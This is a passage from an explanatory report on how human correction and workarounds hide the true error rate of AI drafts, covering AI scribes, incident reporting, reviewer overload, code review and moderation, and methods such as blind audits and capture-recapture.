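| Keeping a parallel record | A ward keeps its own list of doses and ignores the doses in AI-drafted notes | Wrong doses stay in the notes without an edit |
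| Rephrasing the input | A doctor repeats each dose slowly for the microphone | The draft is right, so there is nothing to fix |
| Routing hard cases elsewhere | A doctor switches the scribe off when an interpreter is present | The visit has no draft to edit or reject |

Suppose a scribe drafts a history and a plan of equal length for every visit. Doctors change 5 percent of the words in the histories and 35 percent in the plans, or 20 percent overall. If the doctors start writing the plans themselves, the recorded edit distance falls to 5 percent.

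Override rates can fall in the same way. If doctors reject a diagnostic tool's advice in 4 of 80 simple cases and 10 of 20 complicated ones, the override rate is 14 percent. If they then stop consulting the tool about complicated cases, the rate falls to 5 percent, though the software hasn't improved. The same is true when skeptical users switch a tool off. Counting the visits and note sections for which doctors didn't use the AI would show why the figures fell.

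That count would miss rephrasing. When a doctor takes extra care to phrase things so the scribe can handle them, the draft itself contains fewer errors. Even someone who graded the drafts before any correction would be measuring the scribe's performance and the doctor's effort together.

### Selective use of AI scribes

Guo and colleagues interviewed clinicians about Abridge, a scribe that drafts four sections of a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. They found that clinicians often either edited the drafts extensively or used only the sections they considered more reliable, but they don't report how many did each. One participant in psychiatry called the drafted assessments and plans "severely lacking", because the work involves inferring what patients mean from what they say.

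Since the product lets clinicians choose sections, a doctor who never uses the drafted plan breaks no rule and may see nothing to report.

Eighteen of the 30 clinicians described preparing or speaking differently so that the scribe would capture more. When a patient points to a rash, one doctor says aloud that it is on the right arm. Another narrates each step of a rectal exam, and others summarize the visit or go through the plan problem by problem at the end. Some also had to copy and paste text because the drafts didn't fit the way the record system files notes under each diagnosis.

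These habits take time during the visit, which a measure of editing time would miss. Guo and colleagues also warn that using more medical jargon for the scribe could confuse patients, especially those with limited English. The researchers don't know how thorough clinicians are about saying things aloud. Most participants had used the scribe for more than 50 visits, so the study provides little evidence about people who gave up on it.

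General practitioners (GPs) in the UK also find that the scribes do worse in some consultations than in others. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025, 141 of whom were using an ambient scribe. Among these users, 44 percent found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their documentation. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all of the scribe's documentation, while 16 percent corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14 percent rated them significant to critical.

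The GPs most often named these situations as producing more errors.

| Consultation | Share of the 141 users |
|---|---|
| Several patients or carers in the room | 38% |
| Complex medical history | 35% |
| Patient's first language is not English | 31% |
| Patient with a speech impairment | 21% |
| Noisy surroundings | 20% |
| Patient with a cognitive impairment | 13% |

Blease and colleagues suggest extra checking in harder consultations and say that avoiding the scribe may sometimes be appropriate. This advice is sensible for the individual patient, but leaving the scribe off also removes the patients it serves worst from its average results. The researchers recommend examining accuracy separately for different patient groups, which would help only if the clinic also counted the visits in each group where the GP left the scribe off.

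All the survey's figures are self-reported, and current users may be unusually enthusiastic. Eighty percent said the scribe reduced their documentation time. The survey covered errors and corrections, but not whether GPs had reported the errors to anyone.

### What a barcode study found

Koppel and colleagues' study of hospital barcode systems is a good example of how to investigate workarounds, although the systems did not use AI. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. The computer warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the order.

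The researchers had begun separately, some at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and others at hospitals on the East Coast, and then realized that they were seeing the same behavior. They combined work from 2003 to 2006 that used five methods:

- They carried out 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses.
- They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, managers and IT staff.
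- They attended staff meetings about the barcode systems and medication safety.
- They took part in a *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which a team maps a process and lists how each step could go wrong. The team listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them involving the barcode system.
- They analyzed a month of override logs from four hospitals, covering 307,698 doses.

The researchers learned what nurses did, and in what order, by watching them. The reasons nurses entered for overrides suggested causes that nobody had seen or mentioned, which the researchers used to plan further observations and interviews. They also checked hospital policies before calling anything a workaround.

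The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, nurses or doctors skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In one, nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorized steps. For example, some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs or wore them on belt rings, so that they could scan them without going to the bedside.

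The researchers found 31 probable causes, in five groups.

| Group | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than another method |
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends a tablet of the wrong strength |
| Patient | 2 | Scanning would wake the patient |
| Environment | 3 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |

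Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. Most workarounds had several possible causes, and the researchers linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes. Telling nurses to scan every drug would not fix dead batteries or torn labels.

The override logs were useful but usually left out the cause of the override. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of doses. For 24,620 (77 percent) of the 31,772 overrides that the researchers could classify, the logs recorded only a failure to scan, which could mean a damaged barcode, a broken scanner or something else.

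The logs provided evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround, whereas observation provided evidence for 13. A nurse who scans a copy of a patient's wristband on a doorjamb produces a valid scan, and the log would look the same if the nurse then gave the drug to the wrong patient.

The study did not measure how often each workaround occurred or how much harm it caused. The nurses knew they were being watched, which probably made them follow the rules more closely. The barcode systems also had benefits. Over one later year, warnings at the four East Coast hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were doing 23,828 times.

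Staff often reported many of the workarounds, and committees discussed them. Vendors also knew about many of them. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that a poor fit with clinical work could still undermine the technology's benefits. Reporting a workaround therefore isn't enough if nobody removes its cause.

A hospital could study an AI scribe in the same way. The scribe's usage log might show that cardiologists rarely insert the drafted plan, and interviews could establish why. An observer in the room would notice a doctor describing a rash aloud for the microphone, which would not be apparent from the log or the finished note.

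### How reports get lost

An incident report can fail at several points. Someone has to recognize the problem and have a reason to report it, and the form has to let them describe it. Then someone else has to classify the report correctly and act on it.

Errors often go unreported because staff don't notice them. *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, by Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, compared errors found in an audit of patient records at two Australian children's hospitals with the hospitals' incident reports. The audit found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of them (26.1 percent) and reported 25 (1.1 percent). Assuming staff had noticed all the errors they reported, they reported only about 4 percent of those they noticed. Even if they had reported every error they noticed, nearly three-quarters of the total would have gone unreported.

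Errors that hurt patients were more likely to appear in incident reports, but still too rarely for the reports to be a reliable count. Of 40 prescribing errors associated with actual harm, four had a report. None of the 2,883 observed errors in giving drugs had one, including the 144 associated with harm.

*What are incident reports telling us?*, an earlier study by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, had similar results. Staff at two teaching hospitals in Sydney noticed about 22 percent of clinically important prescribing errors and reported 1.3 percent.

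American hospitals appear to do better at capturing harm from any cause in any monitoring system. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of harm events among hospitalized Medicare patients, compared with 86 percent in HHS OIG's 2012 report. According to *Fierce Healthcare*'s "More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems", the inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm.

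People who recognize a problem may be afraid to report it. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, included a culture of blame in its top ten safety concerns for 2026 (HIT Consultant, 2026). *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining them. Reporting a workaround can feel riskier than reporting a software fault, because the reporter has to admit departing from procedure. A manager might also ban the workaround without fixing the fault, leaving the reporter worse off.

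Even when staff file reports, people need consistent categories to find patterns in them. Healthcare managers interviewed for *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* said people often classify incidents inconsistently. If an AI scribe records a wrong dose, one hospital might file the report under medication and another under documentation.

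HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Hospitals also often fail to report these events to outside bodies. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events externally, and they reported five.

### Reports that don't mention AI

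Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, analyzed 326,672 event reports from Pennsylvania. Although the state collects many reports, the Patient Safety Authority (2025), the agency that analyzes them, had found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor.

The agency warns that this number may be too low. Its analysts may miss AI's role if the reporter doesn't write "AI", "artificial intelligence" or the product's name. Reporters may also not know that a device uses AI, or that its design contributed to the problem. If a nurse reports that a note contained the wrong dose, the report may give no sign that software drafted the note.

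A checkbox for AI would help when the reporter knows that AI was involved. *From model failure to system harm* proposes a more detailed form that records the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did in response and whether the problem has happened before. It also asks how many times people used the system, where that can be defined, because ten reports from 1,000 notes is a much higher rate than ten from a million. For workarounds, the most important field is the user's response, because a form about errors would otherwise have no place for "I stopped using it for medication lists". Busy clinicians are unlikely to fill in every field, so the software should fill in as many as it can.

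ECRI has expanded its national reporting network to collect reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. ECRI investigates reports and shares the findings with the people who submitted them, which gives clinicians some reason to report. HIT Consultant says ECRI also issues hazard alerts about wider risks to manufacturers, hospital leaders and regulators.

AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen AI output in the past year that they thought was incorrect or misleading, and 9 percent reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected care. In the UK survey, 32 percent of GPs using scribes said they found errors often or always. The two groups work in different health systems and answered different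 questions, but the contrast suggests that many errors that users notice may never reach the people in charge of safety.

Researchers don't always look for such problems either. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two studies (18.2 percent) had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. None of the reviewed studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

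### Rising counts and workarounds that become routine

A rise in reports can be good news. Suppose a hospital has 200 errors in a year and staff report 2 percent of them, or four. The next year it has 100 errors, but it has introduced a simpler form and staff report 10 percent. Reports rise to ten although errors have halved.

In Sydney, the hospital with more incident reports had a lower error rate at audit. *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study of companies' financial filings, notes that research in other safety-critical fields has found that incentives and confidential, non-punitive reporting channels can strongly affect recorded incident rates. A hospital that rewards managers for low incident counts may therefore get fewer reports without becoming safer.

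Counts of workarounds can also fall because people have become used to a problem. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some workarounds had already become "best practices" at their hospitals, in which case the study would not have counted them. This could easily happen with AI scribes. Guo and colleagues suggest that clinicians may benefit from adopting "AI-aware" ways of communicating. If a hospital teaches new doctors to describe every gesture aloud, they will see this as part of using the scribe and have no departure from procedure to report, even though they are still compensating for a tool that can't see the patient. Recording why the hospital introduced the practice would give someone a reason to check later whether it was still necessary.

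### Watching and asking

Direct observation can find errors that the people doing the work don't recognize or choose not to report. Westbrook and colleagues observed 180 nurses giving 7,451 drugs and found at least one error in 2,043 cases, none of which had an incident report.

The main drawback of observation is the time it takes. If doctors use a particular workaround in one visit out of 50, an observer who sits in on 25 visits a day will see it about once every two days. Patients may also not want another person in the room, and doctors may behave differently when watched. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of four Dutch hospitals, used disguised observation, in which the people being watched don't know what the observer is looking for, but this doesn't save the observer any time.

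Interviews cost less than reviewing records and can reveal what kinds of problem exist, though not how common they are. In *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, researchers asked hospital staff about the benefits and drawbacks of their prescribing system. Staff volunteered many accounts of possible errors and other people's near misses, without having to admit their own errors. These accounts covered the same types of error that a review of records had found.

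Asking people a short question while they work can catch things they would forget by the time of an interview. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which clinicians audited random notes and reported what they found. Like other self-reports, these audits can include only errors clinicians notice.

To find workarounds, a clinic could ask GPs, "Did you avoid the scribe, or change how you spoke for it, during this visit?" Most of the GPs in the UK survey saw at least 26 patients a day, but the clinic could ask about only three of each GP's daily visits. At ten seconds per answer, this would take each GP half a minute a day, and 20 GPs would produce 1,200 answers in 20 working days. The clinic should choose the visits from the appointment list, because the scribe's own software would leave out every visit for which the GP had switched it off.

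Asking people after every visit could make their answers as vague as most of the reasons nurses gave for barcode overrides. They may answer more honestly if their manager receives only the totals.

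## What happens when reviewers miss errors, are overloaded or are removed

When a clinic asks its GPs about workarounds, they can describe only the faults they noticed. Correcting errors also depends on noticing them, and on having enough time and enough reviewers. If reviewers notice fewer errors, have less time or are reduced in number, the catch rate (k in the earlier formula) falls and more draft errors reach the people who rely on the output.

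### Errors that doctors sent on to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

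Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

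For each faulty draft, at least four doctors edited the text but left the error in. An edit log would record their changes, and a hospital might take these as a sign of careful review.

The doctors caught about one-third of the errors. Since 22 percent of the drafts contained an error, about 15 percent of the messages sent would still have contained one, assuming the doctors added none of their own. The 15 percent figure can't be applied to real clinics because the researchers chose how many drafts would be faulty.

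The catch rate could also differ in practice. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might catch an even smaller share of errors from a tool that makes a mistake in one draft in 100. But every doctor in the study worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

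Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. A hospital relying on a satisfaction survey would have had little warning that its doctors were missing most of the errors.

### Similar editing, different numbers of errors

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether people oversee a writing assistant better when they understand how it works. In the study, 48 people with little experience of such tools used the assistant to write a cover letter. It offered up to five ways to continue a sentence, and the researchers had it add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

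If people had chosen suggestions at random, about 40 percent of those they accepted would have been faulty. The actual share was 14.6 percent in the group that learned only how to use the assistant and 22.6 percent in the group that also learned how it worked, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). There is stronger evidence that the second group accepted more faulty suggestions per word, about three in a 300-word letter compared with about two for the first group. The second group's final letters also contained more errors, according to the grammar checker Grammarly.

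The usual indicators would not have revealed this. The groups accepted similar shares of the suggestions they requested (65 and 69 percent) and soon afterward deleted text equal to 17 and 18 percent of the accepted characters. The researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant differences either.

The study is weaker evidence that explaining a tool makes people less careful. In a pilot with eight people, the better-informed group instead accepted a smaller share of faulty suggestions. In the main study, 67 percent of the first group were native English speakers, compared with 42 percent of the second. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this difference explained the result, but such an effect could easily go undetected in a study of 48 people.

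All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, and some described avoiding or fixing them. Nobody described accepting a faulty suggestion unchanged, although it appears from the data that some people did. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how thoroughly they correct AI output.

### How a queue of corrections grows

The doctors and letter writers could correct an error as soon as they saw it. In other workplaces, someone flags a faulty draft, which then waits for a specialist to correct it. A small rise in the draft error rate can then cause a very large delay.

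Suppose one editor can make an average of 10 corrections an hour. The simplest standard model of this situation is the *M/M/1 queue*. Each M stands for "memoryless", which means that the time already spent waiting for the next draft, or working on the current one, gives no clue about how much longer it will take. The 1 means there is one editor. The model assumes that:

- faulty drafts arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate;
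- correction times vary randomly around an average of six minutes, with many short corrections and a few very long ones;
- the editor takes drafts in order and never stops working while any are waiting;
- no draft leaves the queue uncorrected, however long it waits.

Let λ be the average number of arrivals per hour and μ the average number of corrections the editor can make. In the long run, the queue must grow from n drafts to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. The chance of finding n + 1 drafts is therefore λ/μ times the chance of finding n. Adding up these chances gives an average of λ/(μ − λ) drafts waiting or under correction. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from arrival to completed correction:

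average time = 1/(μ − λ)

| Faulty drafts per hour | Average time until corrected | Average number waiting or under correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Drafts wait even when the editor has enough capacity on average, because they arrive in bunches and the editor can't save idle time for busy periods. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the average queue keeps growing.

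If an AI system produces 40 drafts an hour and 20 percent need correction, the editor receives eight an hour. If the error rate rises to just under 24 percent, the editor receives 9.5 an hour. The editor's output rises by less than a fifth, but the average time until a draft is corrected rises from half an hour to two hours.

These times depend on the assumptions. If every correction took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about 63 minutes instead of two hours. Editors may also hurry when the queue is long, and managers may release drafts without correction. Either response would shorten the delay but probably leave more errors in the delivered output.

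### Decompensation

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes *decompensation*, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as challenges build up. Performance holds while the system has reserves and drops when they run out. The controller in the earlier example, which hides a leak until its valve is fully open, follows this pattern.

A team of correctors can fail in the same way. Suppose a team checks 1,000 drafts a month and can fix at most 200 errors. While it has time to spare, it misses only 10 errors.

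| Errors in drafts | Errors fixed | Further fixes the team had time for | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 110 | 1% |
| 150 | 140 | 60 | 1% |
| 200 | 190 | 10 | 1% |
| 250 | 200 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 10% |

When draft errors double from 100 to 200, the quality report doesn't change. Another 50 draft errors then make the delivered error rate five times as high. A manager who saw only the last column might look for something that went badly wrong that month, although the drafts had been getting worse all along. She could have seen some warning in the third column.

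The change is unlikely to be this abrupt in practice. Tired reviewers may miss more errors well before they run out of time, or a manager may notice the strain and bring in help. Woods and Branlat take their examples from firefighting and crisis management, so they explain how such a collapse could happen but don't show how common it is among people who correct AI.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

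In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

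AI probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times, and some other methods gave smaller gains. Whatever the cause, the number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

The company's published percentages give a rough idea of how its reviewers coped. This table converts them into counts, with the starting volume set to 100 pull requests, assuming that the review percentages cover about the same periods as the volumes.

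| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many as before received no human review. The number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures suggest that reviewers had little time for more detailed review, although a reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add.

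Waiting times rose as they would in an overloaded queue, until the company let more work bypass it. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, and about 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 the figure was still around 73 hours. The same figure for all merged pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because fewer of them went through detailed human review. A manager who tracked only the overall figure could have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

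He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91 to 85 percent. With three times the volume, about five times as many pull requests went unmerged. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

### Why the revert rate stayed low

The simplest explanation is that the drafts contained fewer errors, so less human review did no harm. He and colleagues can't test this directly, because nobody graded the code before correction. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes. AI-authored pull requests were larger than others, but size alone is weak evidence of how likely a change is to contain an error.

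Automated reviewers may instead have caught errors that people used to catch. They covered 19 percent of pull requests at the start and 84 percent by the end, so the timing fits, but the study didn't measure how many real faults they found.

People may also have compensated by working harder. AI-authored pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge, which could mean more careful reading or more waiting. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Developers may also have fixed more of the AI's errors before opening a pull request. There is little support for this in the time from first commit to pull request, which was slightly shorter for AI-authored code. However, that time does not include corrections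 made before the first commit.

The remaining possibility is that more errors got through but didn't show up in the indicators. Reverting a change is drastic, and programmers can repair a fault with an ordinary change instead. After adjustment for differences between developers, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Some of these fixes may have repaired errors in the new AI-written code, in which case each repair also counted toward the company's productivity target. He and colleagues couldn't tell these fixes from repairs to older code, and part of the increase may come from AI tools labeling more of their work as fixes.

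He and colleagues also found that, within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is weak reassurance, because the comparison misses fixes by other developers and faults that took longer to appear.

The evidence makes a sudden, large rise in reverts unlikely. It doesn't establish that the company could safely reduce human review, and it can't separate the effect of better drafts from the effects of better automated checking, extra human effort or undetected errors.

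In open-source projects, review also seems to depend on who contributes the code, not only on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations that work on AI, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

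### Fewer reviewers at YouTube

YouTube cut back human review in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and relied more on software to remove videos. From the first quarter to the second, appeals against removals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000. Reinstatements equaled about 25 percent of appeals before the change and 50 percent after it.

Some of the new reinstatements probably reversed mistaken removals that reviewers would previously have prevented, as the moderator did with the war photograph.

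But YouTube also chose to remove more content while it had fewer reviewers. If it let the software act on weaker evidence, more of the proposed removals would have been wrong even with every reviewer still at work. In an invented example, a strict setting proposes 100 wrong removals, a looser one proposes 400, and reviewers stop 80 percent of them. Switching to the looser setting and removing all the reviewers would then raise the number of wrong removals from 20 to 400.

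| Wrong removals | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 20 | 100 |
| Looser setting | 80 | 400 |

Removing the reviewers alone adds 80 wrong removals, and loosening the setting alone adds 60. Doing both adds 380, because nobody stops the extra errors from the looser setting. YouTube's figures cover only the equivalent of before either change and after both, so they can't show how much of the increase came from each. They also leave out wrong removals that nobody appealed.

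Meta began replacing human reviewers with AI in 2026 and claimed that this reduced errors. To test that claim, someone would have to compare the AI's decisions with the reviewers' decisions on the same posts, including posts that neither had flagged. Without the unflagged posts, the AI could appear more accurate because it made fewer wrong removals, even if it missed more violations. The comparison would also have to use the AI's decisions as they were before any remaining reviewers corrected them.

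### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford found that its automated quality systems lacked knowledge its experienced engineers had. Charles Poon, the company's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly assumed that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, he said some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in these systems.

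Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford hired about 350 veteran engineers over three years, including former employees and people from its suppliers. They train younger engineers, reprogram AI tools that weren't working well, and hold mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before production starts.

The evidence does not establish that all 350 were rehired, as several headlines claimed. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes a statement in which Ford says it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". GoAuto describes them as brought back, hired or promoted. None of these accounts gives the number who had worked at Ford before, or shows that Ford had dismissed them to make way for AI.

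Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality survey between 2025 and 2026. The veterans may have contributed, but Ford was making other changes too. It had put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader in 2023. It also had AI vision systems in 33 plants that alerted workers to problems such as faulty hose connections so they could fix them before the part moved on. Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day* reports Ford's claim that early warranty figures improved after it began taking engines apart every day to inspect them.

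The timing doesn't show how much the veterans contributed. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, about two years after the hiring began, but recalls often concern vehicles designed long before. Rogelberg reports that Ford still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, which its chief operating officer called a lagging measure. Comparing vehicles whose designs the veterans reviewed with similar vehicles whose designs they didn't review would give a better estimate of their contribution than the company's overall ranking.

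## Ways to measure the draft before people correct it

Ford's quality ranking and an audit of signed notes both measure a product after people have corrected it. To learn how good the drafts were, an organization has to examine them before correction or find out what share of errors its correctors miss.

### Scoring a random sample of drafts

The most direct method is a blind audit. The software saves copies of randomly chosen drafts before anyone can edit them. Reviewers who have not seen the final versions then check the copies against a source, such as the recording of the visit. The share of copies with an error that matters is an estimate of the draft error rate, e.

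The sample should come from all the drafts the system produced, including those people discarded. Reviewers should not see the signed note before they assess the draft, because they might assume the note is correct and miss the errors the doctor missed.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 drafts, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of faulty drafts is about 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of drawing 300 good drafts would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts. This assumes that reviewers notice every faulty draft. If they notice only 60 percent of them, the bound for 300 drafts rises to about 1.7 percent.

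For the team with 1,000 drafts a month, a monthly sample of 300 would be large enough to reveal April's decline. If reviewers found errors in 10 percent of the March sample and 20 percent of the April sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 7 to 14 percent for March and 16 to 25 percent for April. With a monthly sample of only 100, the intervals would overlap.

The main drawback is the time this takes. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians took about 10 minutes to rate each AI-written summary. At that pace, scoring 300 drafts would take 50 hours, more than the team spent correcting all 1,000 in March. Few organizations could do this every month, but many could do it before signing a contract and after a major software update.

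Once the reviewers have scored the drafts, they can open the final versions to estimate the catch rate, k. If 27 of the 30 errors they found in March are gone, k is about 90 percent. This estimate will be too high if the reviewers and the team tend to overlook the same errors.

The result also depends on what the reviewers count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the 565 unedited notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models then rejected any they could reasonably dispute. By this standard, 31.3 percent of notes contained at least one error. When the researchers reviewed a fifth of the notes again under other standards, the share with an error ranged from 28 to 97 percent.

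Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which proposed errors the panel had accepted. The first upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors and all nine rejected ones. The second upheld all 12 accepted errors and all four rejected ones. Either the strict standard leaves out real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged. The researchers work for an AI-evaluation company, although none of the three scribes was theirs.

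If a hospital changes its instructions to reviewers between two audits, the measured error rate could double even if the AI scribe stayed the same. Rescoring some old drafts at each audit would reveal this.

Hospitals could also use Fox and colleagues' approach of feeding recorded consultations to the software by replaying the same recordings after each update. Doctors then can't improve the result by speaking more carefully for the microphone. But a fixed set of recordings may gradually stop resembling current visits, and the software may lack information it would normally have. None of the three scribes received a patient record, which might have prevented the invented identities and dates in their notes. If those errors aren't counted, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8 percent.

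### Capture-recapture

Two reviewers who check the same drafts independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer finds 60 percent of all errors, then those 30 errors are 60 percent of a total of 50. In general,

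estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors on both lists

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four remain.

This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first one missed as an error the first one found. In practice, some errors are harder than others for everyone to find. Suppose a set of notes contains 50 garbled drug names and 50 omissions, and each reviewer finds 80 percent of the names and 20 percent of the omissions.

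| | Garbled names | Omissions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by at least one | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 50 | 50 | about 74 |

The estimate for all errors is that about eight remain, but the true number is 34. The easy errors make the two lists look more alike, so the reviewers seem more thorough than they are. Estimating each type separately solves the problem in this example. But with real notes, an estimate based on two shared omissions would be very uncertain, and some omissions would still be harder to find than others.

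The estimate can also be too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. If a hospital paired a doctor with an AI reviewer and they looked for different things, their lists might share only 6 errors instead of 24, and the formula would give a total of 200. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding matches.

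Breast cancer screening gives some idea of what can remain undetected after two independent checks. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a program in which two radiologists independently read the mammograms of 99,013 women. Screening found 704 cancers, and another 162 came to light later. Some of those 162 may not have been visible when the radiologists looked, so the radiologists did not necessarily overlook them all.

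Capture-recapture takes twice the reviewing time of a single check, and someone must also decide which entries on the two lists describe the same error.

### Planting known errors

If an organization plants errors in the drafts, it knows how many of them there are to find. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags. The share of planted errors that people fix estimates the catch rate.

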